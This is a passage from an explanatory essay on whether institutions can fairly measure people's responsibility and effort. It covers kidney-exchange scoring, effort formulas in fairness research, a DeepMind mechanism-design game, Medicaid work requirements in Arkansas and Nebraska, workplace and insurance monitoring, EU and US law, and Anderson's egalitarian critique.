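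The heavy drinker's score of 0.10 measures how many people agree on the choice, not how much they think is at stake, so it isn't a responsibility weight that makes a heavy drinker's life count for a tenth as much. If everyone thought the light drinker had a very slightly better claim, the heavy drinker's score would be close to zero. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their scores. In one simulation, they replaced the scores with weights between 0.993 and 1 in the same order, and the results hardly changed. The algorithm used the weights only to break ties, and even a tiny difference is enough to do that, as with Ana and Ben when the drug would help them equally.

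Breaking ties can still affect many patients. In simulations of five years of exchanges, the ordinary and adjusted algorithms each matched about 62 percent of patients. But under the adjusted algorithm, patients with the highest score were matched nearly twice as often as those with the lowest, who were 70 and had both a history of heavy drinking and skin cancer in remission. Almost all of the difference was among hard-to-match pairs, such as those where the patient has blood type O. Two heavy drinkers with identical histories could therefore be penalized very differently for drinking because of their blood types, which neither chose.

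The profiles did not include why a patient drank, how long he had been drinking, or whether he had tried to stop. Like Andre's spectators, participants had to judge the recorded behaviour without knowing its causes. Some may have chosen the other patient only because they expected a transplant to be less successful in a heavy drinker. The scores combine that medical reason with blame.

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) makes another criticism of fixed scores, that an algorithm will always choose the higher-scoring patient. The healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scores 0.103 and the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scores 0.070. Based on those scores, about 40 percent of people would choose the 70-year-old, but if the two tied for a kidney, the algorithm would give it to the younger patient every time.

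Freedman and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. They conclude that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents such a system. That seems right about collecting judgments and putting them into an algorithm, but it's much less clear that the judgments measure what a patient is responsible for.

### The distance still to go

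Some researchers define effort by what a person would still have to do. Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, set out an earlier version of this idea, which starts with something a person could change, such as savings. If t is their current level and Ψ(γ) is the lowest level at which their expected chance of a good outcome reaches γ, then

minimum effort = Ψ(γ) − t

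Suppose Nadia and Felix belong to different ethnic groups but are otherwise similar. Each has $6,000 in savings, and γ is a 70 percent chance of getting a loan. Felix would reach that chance with $8,000 in savings and Nadia with $11,000, so his minimum effort is saving $2,000 more and hers is saving $5,000 more. In practice, the researchers estimate these levels from similar people in each group. The $3,000 gap is good evidence that the bank requires more savings from people like Nadia.

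The formula for minimum effort depends only on how much Nadia and Felix have now, not on how hard either of them has tried. Nadia may have saved her $6,000 over four years of cleaning offices, while Felix got his from his grandfather. If Nadia saves another $1,000, her minimum effort falls to $4,000, so a bank that used this number to score diligence would give her a lower score because she saved.

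Raimondi and colleagues wanted to allow for more than one kind of change. They used algorithmic recourse, which means searching for the cheapest set of changes that would reverse a decision. One common way to calculate the cost is

cost = Σ |change in feature j| ÷ range of feature j

If applicants' savings range from $0 to $50,000, saving another $5,000 counts as 0.1 units of effort. If their time in their current job ranges from 0 to 20 years, staying two more years also counts as 0.1. The two steps count as equally hard, although staying in a job may take no unusual effort and a cleaner may not earn enough to save $5,000.

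The method lets an analyst give each change its own weight, but Raimondi and colleagues weighted all features equally in their tests on artificial data and a German credit data set. To choose realistic weights for Nadia, the bank would need to know how hard it is to save in her position, which is much of the problem of measuring her effort.

The calculation also requires a causal model, because changing one feature can affect others. For example, a better-paid job might raise Nadia's savings as well as her income. The researchers assume that the model leaves out no common causes. They also report the share of people in each group for whom no feasible change would be enough. Without that figure, a group could appear to need little effort to get a loan only because the average excluded people who had no way of getting one.

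In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to defining effort this way. If the bank replaces its model, Nadia's distance from approval may change even though her history hasn't. The distance is also undefined for people who already have a loan, so an auditor can't compare their effort with anyone else's. These are good reasons not to use recourse to measure past effort, but they matter much less for Raimondi and colleagues' question of whether an automated system makes it harder for some groups to reverse a bad decision.

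### Effort as acceleration

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure the effort people have already made. Drawing on philosophy, they treated effort as a kind of force, and they adapted the physics formula for force, mass times acceleration. Mass (m) represents the disadvantages that hold a person back, and acceleration (A) is based on how the person's record changes over time. By this formula, if two people's incomes rise by the same amount, the more disadvantaged person has made more effort.

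They illustrate acceleration with someone who earns $60,000, $90,000 and $100,000 in three successive years. Her income rises by $30,000 and then by $10,000. Acceleration is the change in the rate of change, so it would be 10,000 − 30,000 = −$20,000, which suggests negative effort from someone whose pay went up every year. To avoid this, the researchers use her running total instead:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
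|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $60,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Running total | $60,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Increase in the total | – | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Acceleration | – | – | +$10,000 |

The answer is now positive, but the acceleration of the running total is only the latest change in annual income, so the first year drops out. Her score would be the same if she had earned $10,000 in that year and then jumped to $90,000. The study uses four years of records and averages two accelerations, which equals half the difference between income in the fourth year and income in the second. The omission of the first year is easy to fix by starting the running total at zero one year earlier.

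#### When income falls

A harder problem arises when income falls. Multiplying disadvantage by acceleration gives a disadvantaged person more credit for a rise, but also a larger penalty for a fall. The researchers didn't want that, so they passed acceleration through a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

effort = m × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−A))

where A is in units of $10,000 and e is about 2.718. Effort is now always positive, and for any given change in income the more disadvantaged person scores higher.

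The researchers needed a value of m for each person to apply the formula, but their data didn't include childhood circumstances. They instead took the 2012 child poverty rate for each person's race and divided it by the highest rate for any race. The rate was 39 percent for Black children and 13 percent for white children, so every Black person got an m of 1 and every white person an m of 0.33. The table shows the resulting effort scores.

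| Average change in income per year | Effort score, Black household | Effort score, white household |
|---|---|---|
| +$20,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| +$10,000 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| −$10,000 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

A Black household whose income falls by $10,000 a year scores higher than a white household whose income rises by $10,000 a year. No white household can score above 0.33, however fast its income rises, and a Black household whose income falls by less than about $6,900 a year scores higher than any white household can.

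A family that loses its main earner and keeps its income from falling by more than $5,000 may have worked very hard. But the formula gives the same score to a family whose income fell because someone stopped trying. It also gives m = 1 to the daughter of two Black surgeons and m = 0.33 to a white man who grew up in poverty. The researchers call race an imperfect proxy, and the imperfection matters a lot here because, at a poverty rate of 39 percent, most Black children were not poor. Most of the adults in the data had also grown up long before 2012.

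#### Steady effort

The comparison with physics assumes no friction, so an object keeps moving at a constant speed without any force. A job is different because someone who stops working soon stops earning. A nurse who earns $60,000 every year has an acceleration of zero, and so does a landlord who collects $60,000 in rent every year without working. If they have the same m, they have the same effort score.

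For arrests, where a downward trend is good, the formula reverses the direction. Suppose two men have the same m. One has no arrests in four years. The other has none in the first year, six in the second, three in the third and none in the fourth. The first man scores 0.50 × m and the second scores 0.95 × m. Giving up crime may well take more effort than never starting, but the second man gets no credit until his arrests begin to fall, and his score would be the same if they fell only because the police had moved their patrols.

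#### What the experiment tested

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment with 149 American graduates to see whether people care about trends. Each participant compared either pairs of defendants by their arrests or pairs of households by their incomes, over four years. For each pair, they rated how different the trends were, how different the four-year totals were, and then how different the two cases were overall. A correlation of 1 in this table would mean two ratings always rise together.

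| Correlation with judged overall difference | Arrests | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in trend | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Difference in total | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Participants also assigned risk scores they considered fair. The difference between two people's scores correlated more strongly with the difference in their trends (0.42 for arrests and 0.50 for income) than with the difference in their totals (0.21 and 0.25).

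The experiment is good evidence that people find trends relevant when they compare two records. It does not show that a trend measures effort, because nobody asked participants which person had tried harder. A participant might care about rising arrests because they make another arrest more likely, just as a lender might care about falling income because it makes default more likely. Participants also rated trends and totals immediately before rating the overall difference, which probably drew their attention to both. The ratings did not involve m, so they do not support multiplying by disadvantage. A few participants themselves raised the difficulty that a trend may reflect something other than effort, including one who explained a rating with "Possible retirement or loss of job by B".

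#### Using the score in an audit

One use the researchers propose for the score is to check that a model gives similar risk predictions to people who are similar in both effort and totals. On data from a survey of 704 American households, a random forest model received 0.91 out of 1 for fairness on this check, and an XGBoost model received 0.80.

The other use is to sort people into groups with similar effort scores and compare the average predictions for different races within each group. Because of how m is defined, White people cannot score above 0.33, so any comparison among people with scores above 0.4 excludes them. In the arrest data, Nguyen and colleagues find smaller racial disparities at higher levels of effort, but this may partly reflect which races are left to compare.

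They describe the physics as a metaphor meant to start a debate about better measures, not as an exact translation. The metaphor has some merit, because a record of change contains information that a single total leaves out. But an auditor who used the current formula would mostly be measuring race and recent changes in income.

### A game with known endowments

Researchers rarely know what each person had to work with in real life, but they can set and record it in an experiment. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had people play an investment game in groups of four. One randomly chosen player in each group received 10 coins a round, and the other three all received the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10 coins. Players privately chose how many coins to put into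 a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a set of rules, or "mechanism", divided it among them.

If player i has an endowment of e coins and contributes c of them, the natural measure is the share contributed:

ρ = c ÷ e

Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each poor player contributes 2 of 2. The rich player's share is 0.5 and the others' is 1. The fund receives 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The researchers compared three standard ways to divide it:

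| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each poor player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to ρ ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule is close to the luck egalitarian idea, since it holds players accountable for what they do with their coins but not for how many they receive. One problem is that the rich player lost money by contributing, putting in 5 coins and getting back 2.5. In the experiment, poor players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule, but rich players did not, and less money was available for everyone.

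Koster and colleagues then had an AI system design a mechanism of its own, in four steps:

1. They recorded how people played and voted, and trained neural networks to imitate them.
2. The system tried out rules on these virtual players and learned to maximise their votes.
3. New groups of people played under the AI's rules and under a rival set, then voted for the one they preferred.
4. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

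The final mechanism won 66 percent of the vote against equal division, 61 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal conditions, where the three poorer players received 2 or 4 coins each, it won 47 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split. The mechanism mostly rewarded players for the share of their endowment they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their endowment.

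Sixty-one former players were trained as referees for about an hour and paid £2 for each vote they won. They responded less to players' contributions than the AI's mechanism did. They gave poor players too little for contributing generously from a small endowment, and were less willing to give the rich player a low payout. In the condition tested, 63 percent of new players preferred the AI's mechanism.

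The votes show what players liked but don't test how well ρ measures effort. Giving away coins takes no work, so ρ might be better described as a measure of generosity or willingness to cooperate. Still, it is the only one of the five measures for which the researchers knew each person's circumstances exactly. The coins came from a random draw, so they could not reflect earlier effort, talent or upbringing.

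Dividing by the endowment doesn't remove all of its influence on ρ. Under equal division, poor players contributed a larger share of their coins when their endowments were smaller. Under the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, rich players gave less when the others were poorer. So ρ is partly a response to circumstances. Barry would still accept it as it stands, but Roemer would compare each player only with others in the same position.

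The experiment also doesn't show how much a particular rich player would have given if they had been poor, because players kept the same endowment in all 34 rounds. The researchers could have reassigned endowments between games and observed the same people in both positions. That would come close to measuring counterfactual effort, though experience in one position might change how someone behaves in the other.

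A college could try something similar with time. Suppose Dan looks after his father and has 10 free hours a week, 5 of which he spends studying, while Ada has 50 free hours and studies for 20. Dan studies for 50 percent of his free time and Ada for 40 percent, although she studies four times as long. Comparing these shares seems fairer than comparing hours alone. But the free hours weren't assigned at random, so the college would have to find out how both students spend the rest of the week and decide which of those hours they had a choice about.

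## What would a system have to watch, and what does watching do?

To compare what share of their free time Dan and Ada spend studying, the college would first need records of how they spend the rest of the week. Any estimate of responsibility depends on such records, and people may behave differently once they know an institution is keeping them. Benefit offices, employers and insurers already monitor conduct and attach consequences to it, so there is some evidence on how accurate such records are and how monitoring affects people.

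### The records behind one estimate

To work out v, the part of their effort that people contribute themselves, a system needs records of their conduct and their circumstances. It also needs evidence of how circumstances affect conduct, which means knowing what each person would have done in different circumstances.

| What the system needs | For Ben, the smoker | For Dev, the student |
|---|---|---|
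| Conduct | Years and packs smoked, attempts to quit | Hours studied over several terms, in class and out |
| Circumstances | Whether his parents smoked, when he started, his schooling, his work with asbestos | Parents' income and education, earlier schools, paid work, illness |
| What he would have done otherwise | How much he would have smoked in another family | How long he would have studied in an advantaged home |

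The hospital can start recording Ben's conduct today, but it would miss the thirty years he has already smoked. Roemer counts everything before about age 16 as circumstance, so a record of Ben's circumstances would have to begin at birth. If Ben is sixty, few documents about his childhood home will exist, and the hospital would have to rely on his memory. He would have a reason to report a hard childhood, because it could lower the responsibility assigned to him.

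Evidence of what someone would have done otherwise has to come mostly from other people's records. To rank Dev by Roemer's centile rule, for example, the college needs the study hours of every disadvantaged student. If two of them study 30 hours a week but refuse to let the college log their hours, Dev, at 25 hours, looks like the hardest worker in his type when he is in the middle. So the college can't easily let students opt out, even those who never asked for a tutor.

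### Why a fairer score takes more private data

In the earlier example, Mia, Omar and Tess had all made the same responsible effort, worth 50 points. The table shows what the college would conclude about them as it learns more.

| What the college knows | Mia | Omar | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded score | 68 | 56 | 68 |
| Also parents' income | 59 | 53 | 65 |
| Also how much help each student gets at home | 50 | 50 | 50 |

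Only the bottom row is right. To produce it, the college would have to ask each student who else lives in their home, what those people do for a living and whether they help with homework. Stopping at the middle row would still require the parents' tax details, and it would make the comparison between Mia and Tess worse.

Some of the missing facts are much more sensitive than income. Dan can get credit for looking after his father only if the college learns that his father is ill, and his father never applied to the college for anything. A student who can't study because she has panic attacks or a violent partner would have to tell the college. If she doesn't, the system records no circumstance and attributes her missing hours to lack of effort. Staying silent therefore does the most harm to people whose circumstances are the most painful to disclose. The college could let students volunteer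 this information, but once the information affects who gets help, some students will invent a sick parent, and the college will want a doctor's letter as proof.

Researchers could find out whether the score underrates carers on average by interviewing a few hundred volunteers in confidence. The college could then repair the score or abandon it without keeping a file on everybody's family. But it couldn't correct Dan's score without knowing that he is a carer. Abandoning the score is the only remedy for its unfairness that reduces the private data the college needs.

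### Checking that people look for work

Many countries pay unemployment benefit only to people who are looking for work, and officials check by counting applications or contacts with employers. Claimants usually report these themselves. Officials can verify some of them, but they rarely know how much job searching goes unreported.

Defenders of these checks have some experimental evidence. In the 1990s Maryland randomly assigned benefit claimants to different rules. Claimants who had to contact more employers, or who knew officials would verify their contacts, left benefits somewhat sooner than those under the ordinary rules.

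In a Dutch experiment reported in *Counseling and Monitoring of Unemployed Workers*, van den Berg and van der Klaauw (2006) found no evidence that counselling and monitoring helped people find work faster. Monitoring did lead people to search more through formal channels, which officials can check, and less through informal ones, such as asking friends. A benefit office that looked only at its own files would have seen more effort, although some of that effort had just shifted from informal to formal search. The participants had fairly good job prospects, so monitoring might do more for people who find it harder to get work.

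### Arkansas in 2018

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to make it conditional on work. Under the rules described in *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019), people aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on work or another approved activity, such as training or community service, unless they were exempt. They had to report this online every month, and anyone who missed three months in a year lost their cover. *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020) reports that 18,000 adults had lost it by April 2019, when a federal judge stopped the policy. That was about one in four of the people subject to the requirement, according to *Pain But No Gain*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute critical of work requirements.

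Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults by telephone in late 2018. Nearly 97 percent of those in the target age group had been meeting the requirement, or should have been exempt, before the policy began. This figure includes people who kept their coverage, so it is not the error rate among the removals, but it does limit how many removals can have been correct.

Of every 100 people who had to report, 25 lost their cover. If only 4 of the 100 were really in breach, at least 21 of the 25 removals were wrong. The share in breach was probably higher than 4 percent, because Arkansas had already used its own data to exempt many other people from reporting. But even if it was 12 percent, at least 13 of the 25 removals were wrong. These estimates are rough at best, because they rely on what people told an interviewer about themselves, and only 14 percent of those the researchers contacted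 completed the survey.

The state recorded whether people filed reports, which is a poor guide to whether they worked. Only about half of the people it had told to report did so regularly. Of those who didn't, 32 percent had no internet access and 18 percent found the process confusing. The most common reason, which 40 percent gave, was that they thought they weren't meeting the requirement. The other survey answers from these 22 people indicated that all of them qualified.

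Arkansas had tried to prevent this. Musumeci (2019), in *Disability and Technical Issues Were Key Barriers*, describes four safeguards meant to protect disabled people and people who worked enough hours but had trouble with the monthly reports. Thousands still lost their cover. A safeguard that people have to know about and ask for has the same weakness as the reports, because both depend on people knowing what to do and managing to do it.

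To estimate the policy's effects, Sommers and colleagues compared the target age group with other ages in Arkansas, then made the same comparison in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, which had no such policy. They estimated that the policy reduced the share of people with Medicaid or similar subsidised cover by 13 percentage points and raised the share with no insurance by 7 points. The estimates are imprecise, and the fall in cover could plausibly have been between 3 and 23 points.

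Employment did not increase significantly. If nearly everyone was already working or had a good reason not to, there were few people whose behaviour the rule could change. A third of the people in the target age group with Medicaid or similar cover had also heard nothing about the rule, so it could not have encouraged them to work.

State and federal officials argued that employment would need longer to respond. The 2020 study surveyed another 2,706 people in late 2019, and *Did Medicaid Work Requirements Achieve Their Goals*, a summary for the Commonwealth Fund, again reports no gain in employment. By the time of that survey, the policy had been suspended for about nine months, so the officials never got the longer trial they wanted.

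The summary also reports that the coverage losses largely reversed after the court order, but CBPP says that only 11 percent of the people who lost Medicaid in 2018 regained it in 2019. Both can be true because the survey measured coverage across the whole age group. New people may have joined Medicaid, and some of those removed may have found other insurance.

### The national requirement

In 2025 Congress extended the idea to the whole country. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid with the states, issued detailed rules in June 2026 in its *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule*. The rules apply to adults aged 19 to 64 who are eligible through the programme's expansion to more low-income adults. These adults must spend 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, study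 at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month. CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid* puts the number affected at about 20 million.

The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027. But on 13 November 2026 the government told states they could wait until July before removing anyone, according to ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026). Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January, want to roll back the requirement, though the president could veto a repeal.

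The exemptions amount to an official list of circumstances. Among others, the rule excuses people who are pregnant, disabled or "medically frail", people who care for a child under 14, and people in treatment for addiction. States may also excuse people in counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent or one and a half times the national average. Like Roemer's age of consent, the list has sharp cut-offs, so a mother can lose her exemption on her son's 14th birthday.

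Applying the list requires a lot of personal information. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that states must keep auditable lists of diagnosis codes and exchange data with health insurers. Nebraska's list includes thousands of conditions, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. The state may need only a payslip to find out whether someone worked, but it needs to know about their illnesses and family to judge fairly whether it should have expected them to work.

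Income is easier to check than hours, but it doesn't show how long someone worked. The income test's threshold of $580 equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Someone on that wage has to work all 80 hours to reach it, while someone who earns $29 an hour can do so in 20.

#### First results from Nebraska

Nebraska introduced Medicaid work requirements early, in May 2026, and began removing people from coverage in August. TechTarget's *Neb. Medicaid work requirements yield 7% coverage losses* reports an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of the first four months.

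| | New applications | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| People subject to the requirement | 4,089 | 7,280 |
| Met it | 46% | 34% |
| Exempt | 39% | 57% |
| Refused or removed because of it | 14% | 7% |

Nebraska used automated checks of state and federal databases to confirm that 8 in 10 enrollees qualified, so those people didn't have to send anything. Arkansas, which had relied on monthly reports, removed a much larger share of people, although the figures cover different periods.

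The remaining cases are harder to interpret. Nebraska removed 533 people at renewal but found that only 43 had failed the requirement. The other 490, or 92 percent, lost their cover over paperwork, often because they didn't reply. Wrongful removals among these 490 could amount to anywhere from zero to about 7 percent of everyone up for renewal, depending on how many of them qualified. The published figures don't narrow that range, and a database that contains no evidence of work can't show whether a person was idle or paid in cash.

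People also lost Medicaid over paperwork before the requirement. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* found that paperwork accounted for 53 percent of all removals in September 2025. The 92 percent covers only removals under the new requirement, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that asking people for more proof causes more of them to fail to provide it.

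Nebraska's interim Medicaid director, Jeremy Brunssen, defended the results, telling reporters that the vast majority of people were getting or keeping coverage and that there are many more ways to meet this requirement than an ordinary income test. Enrollees can also claim an exemption by ticking a box on a form, under penalty of perjury. This spares them from handing over documents, and it probably both prevents some wrongful removals and lets through some people who don't qualify. States can accept these declarations only until the end of 2027. After that, they must ask for formal proof, so they will hold more private data, and KFF's researchers think more people could lose coverage.

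Some people who keep their cover are harmed too. CBS News describes Chalandria James, a community health worker in Omaha who applied to renew in July and heard nothing, despite repeated calls. She cancelled a blood pressure check because she didn't know whether she was insured. In September, after several hours in a state office, she learned that she was covered and had been exempt all along because of her young child. The director of a group representing health centres said callers to the state's helpline had waited up to two hours. The line is open only during the day on weekdays, when many of the people who meet the requirement are at work.

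#### Counting appeals

Nebraska looks for its own mistakes. Drew Gonshorowski, then the state's Medicaid director, said in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that he would track how many people appeal, which he called the "ultimate bellwether" of whether the state had got its process right.

Appeals will reveal some errors, but a low number of appeals doesn't show that errors are rare. Suppose 300 of the 490 people who lost cover over paperwork qualified for it, and one in ten of them appealed. The state would see 30 appeals and might conclude that the system worked well. The 22 people in Arkansas who wrongly believed they were in breach had no reason to appeal. Someone who doesn't open letters, or can't get through by phone, will probably miss the appeal deadline too.

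An appeal can settle whether a claimant worked 80 hours, since the claimant can produce a payslip. If the hospital told Ben that his responsibility for his illness was 0.6, he could correct a wrong fact in his file, but no document would prove that the right number was 0.3.

#### The expected benefits

The federal health department projects that the requirement could lift as many as 2.9 million people out of poverty. That estimate depends on conditions such as whether jobs are available, according to the California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary of Medicaid Community Engagement IFC*. Any reduction in poverty would require people to start working or work more. Arkansas showed no sign of such an increase in work in 2018, though it enforced its rule for less than a year. Its officials now expect as many as 42,000 people to lose coverage under the new requirement, according to News From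 The States. Nationally, the Congressional Budget Office expects 5.3 million more adults to be uninsured by 2034.

Brunssen also argued that community engagement is part of being healthy, whatever its effect on employment. That may be true, but 91 percent of the people up for renewal in Nebraska were already engaged in this sense or had an accepted reason not to be.

### Monitoring at work

Employers can record key presses, websites, calls, movements around a warehouse and webcam pictures. They seldom publish error rates, and they could hardly calculate one for effort, because logged activity is only a biased proxy for it. Researchers know more about how monitoring affects workers than about how accurately it measures their effort.

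*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitoring increased stress whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive.

Siegel, König and Lazar had reached similar conclusions in a 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples. They found a correlation of about zero between monitoring and performance, and a small correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56 times in 100. Monitored workers also broke rules slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.09.

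Monitoring and rule-breaking could be correlated because employers monitor staff who already break rules, but an experiment by Thiel and colleagues, in *Stripped of Agency* (2023), suggests that monitoring can also cause rule-breaking. They gave American employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those employees cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for how they behaved. This is a problem for a system meant to measure responsibility, because monitoring people seems to weaken their sense of responsibility.

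Monitoring can help in some cases even if its average effect is zero. Pierce, Snow and McAfee, in *Cleaning House* (2015), studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behaviour, not because the restaurants replaced them. The software searched sales records for a specific kind of misconduct, a much narrower task than judging how hard a waiter is trying. Monitoring probably works best when the employer knows exactly what to look for and can recognise it in the data.

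### Cars and fitness trackers

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a phone or a device in the car record their mileage, speed, sudden braking and time of travel. Jin and Vasserman, in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), studied one large American programme and estimated that drivers became about 30 percent safer while the insurer monitored them. This change substantially benefits other road users as well as the drivers. It also means the insurer was measuring how people drive when they know it is watching, which may differ from how they drive afterwards.

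Health and life insurers have similar schemes for exercise. RAND Europe's *Incentives and Physical Activity* (2018) examined one in which customers received an Apple Watch and paid less for it if they stayed active. Their activity rose by about a third on average. Customers chose whether to join, so those who did may have been more willing than others to exercise more.

Both kinds of record can be wrong about individuals. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child gets the same entry as one who brakes hard because he was looking at his phone, and the device may not be able to identify who is driving. A man can raise his step count by attaching the tracker to his dog. But a car insurer only has to predict accidents, so it doesn't need to know whose fault the risk is. A nurse who drives home at three in the morning may pay more because night driving is more dangerous, even though the hospital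 sets her shifts. An insurer that wanted to charge her only for the risk she was responsible for would have to obtain her rota and find out whether she could have got a daytime job.

Drivers don't always know they are being watched. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling data on people's driving without properly obtaining their consent. Some of the data reached insurers through companies that compile consumer reports. A driver can't dispute a sudden-braking record if she doesn't know it exists.

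### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban applies to companies as well as governments.

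An estimate of responsibility is an evaluation of this kind, so whether it is legal depends mostly on the data and the consequences. A college that used study logs to decide who gets a tutor would be using the data in the setting where it collected them, and giving one student a lower place in the queue may not be disproportionate. A hospital that used Ben's supermarket purchases to put him behind Ana would run a much greater legal risk, as would a benefits office that cut someone's payments because of their school attendance record. To judge effort fairly, a system has to use data from more parts of a person's life, which makes it more likely to break the first part of the ban.

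The Act allows lawful evaluations with a specific purpose, and it doesn't cover simple software that only carries out rules people have written. It therefore might not cover the weighted sum on its own, but it would cover a machine-learning model that estimated r.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that analysed webcam footage to see whether staff looked bored would break this rule, but one that only counted completed tasks would not. Permitted systems that evaluate students or workers, or decide who can receive public benefits, are still generally "high-risk" under the Act. Their developers must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, which start to apply later than the bans.

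The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, is likely to cover more systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right doesn't apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A hospital couldn't avoid the article just by having a clerk approve every result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

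The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and it places special limits on data about health and ethnic origin. The college would have to argue that it needs to know about Dan's father's illness to allocate a tutor. That is easier to argue if the estimate is accurate, but the college has no way to show that it is.

The United States has no general law like these, but some states have begun to regulate automated decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for those groups. An employer there who treated applicants' neighbourhoods as a circumstance would need to be careful. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require businesses that let software make important decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education or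 health care to notify people, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. These rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public college or a benefits office.

An older federal law may be the biggest obstacle to Roemer's rule in American hiring. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting scores on job-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that gave Jack and Jill the same test and ranked each only against people of their own race and sex would be making such an adjustment. The employer could instead group people by their parents' income alone. But then Jill, a black woman, would be in the same type as white men whose parents earned as much as hers, and the system would count any effect of discrimination on her score as a lack of effort.

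## Is it disrespectful to judge people's effort, and can a policy avoid it?

Suppose a hospital could measure Ben's responsibility for his lung disease exactly, using only lawfully collected data. Some philosophers would still object if it used the result. They think a public institution wrongs people when it judges how well they have run their lives, even when it judges correctly.

### Letters from the State Equality Board

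Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, imagines a luck egalitarian state that sends compensation cheques with an explanatory letter from the "State Equality Board". People without marketable talents read that they have little to offer. Ugly and awkward people read that they are getting money because nobody wants to be their friend. Anderson suggests that any self-respecting citizen would be insulted.

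Those letters are about talent and looks, but a letter about effort could hurt just as much. A college that used Roemer's rule would have to tell Dan, who studies five hours a week, that other students from equally difficult backgrounds had tried harder.

Anderson also considers a man who took up smoking as a soldier and later developed lung cancer. Before paying for his treatment, the state would have to decide whether he should have resisted smoking more firmly. Officials would have to consider the pressure from other soldiers and from advertisers, how far smoking relieved his anxiety in combat, and what help he had to quit after the war. Anderson thinks asking these questions invades his privacy. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, she adds that it interferes with his liberty, because anyone who might need help later has to use their opportunities as other people think they should.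 Similarly, the philosopher Norman Daniels, in a passage that Roemer quotes at second hand, calls responsibility tests "intrusive and demeaning" and says they violate concerns about liberty and privacy.

Anderson argues that the tests wouldn't even make people more responsible, since claimants would gain by presenting themselves as helpless. Perfect measurement would remove that incentive, because acting helpless would no longer change the result, but it wouldn't protect the soldier's privacy or liberty.

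Automation doesn't remove the objection either. A computer could estimate Ben's responsibility without any official reading his file, and the hospital could keep the number from him. That might spare him a humiliating interview. But Anderson objects to the state's reasons for helping or refusing people, and she says self-respecting citizens would reject principles that treat them as inferiors even if the state kept those principles secret.

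Her argument about insult is stronger for some circumstances than for others. It may demean a man to learn that the state is compensating him for a lack of talent, but much less so to learn that it has made allowance for his parents' poverty or his manager's prejudice, because neither is a fault in him. If a system listed only circumstances of that kind, it would mainly insult the people it judged not to have tried.

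### Having to prove your own failure

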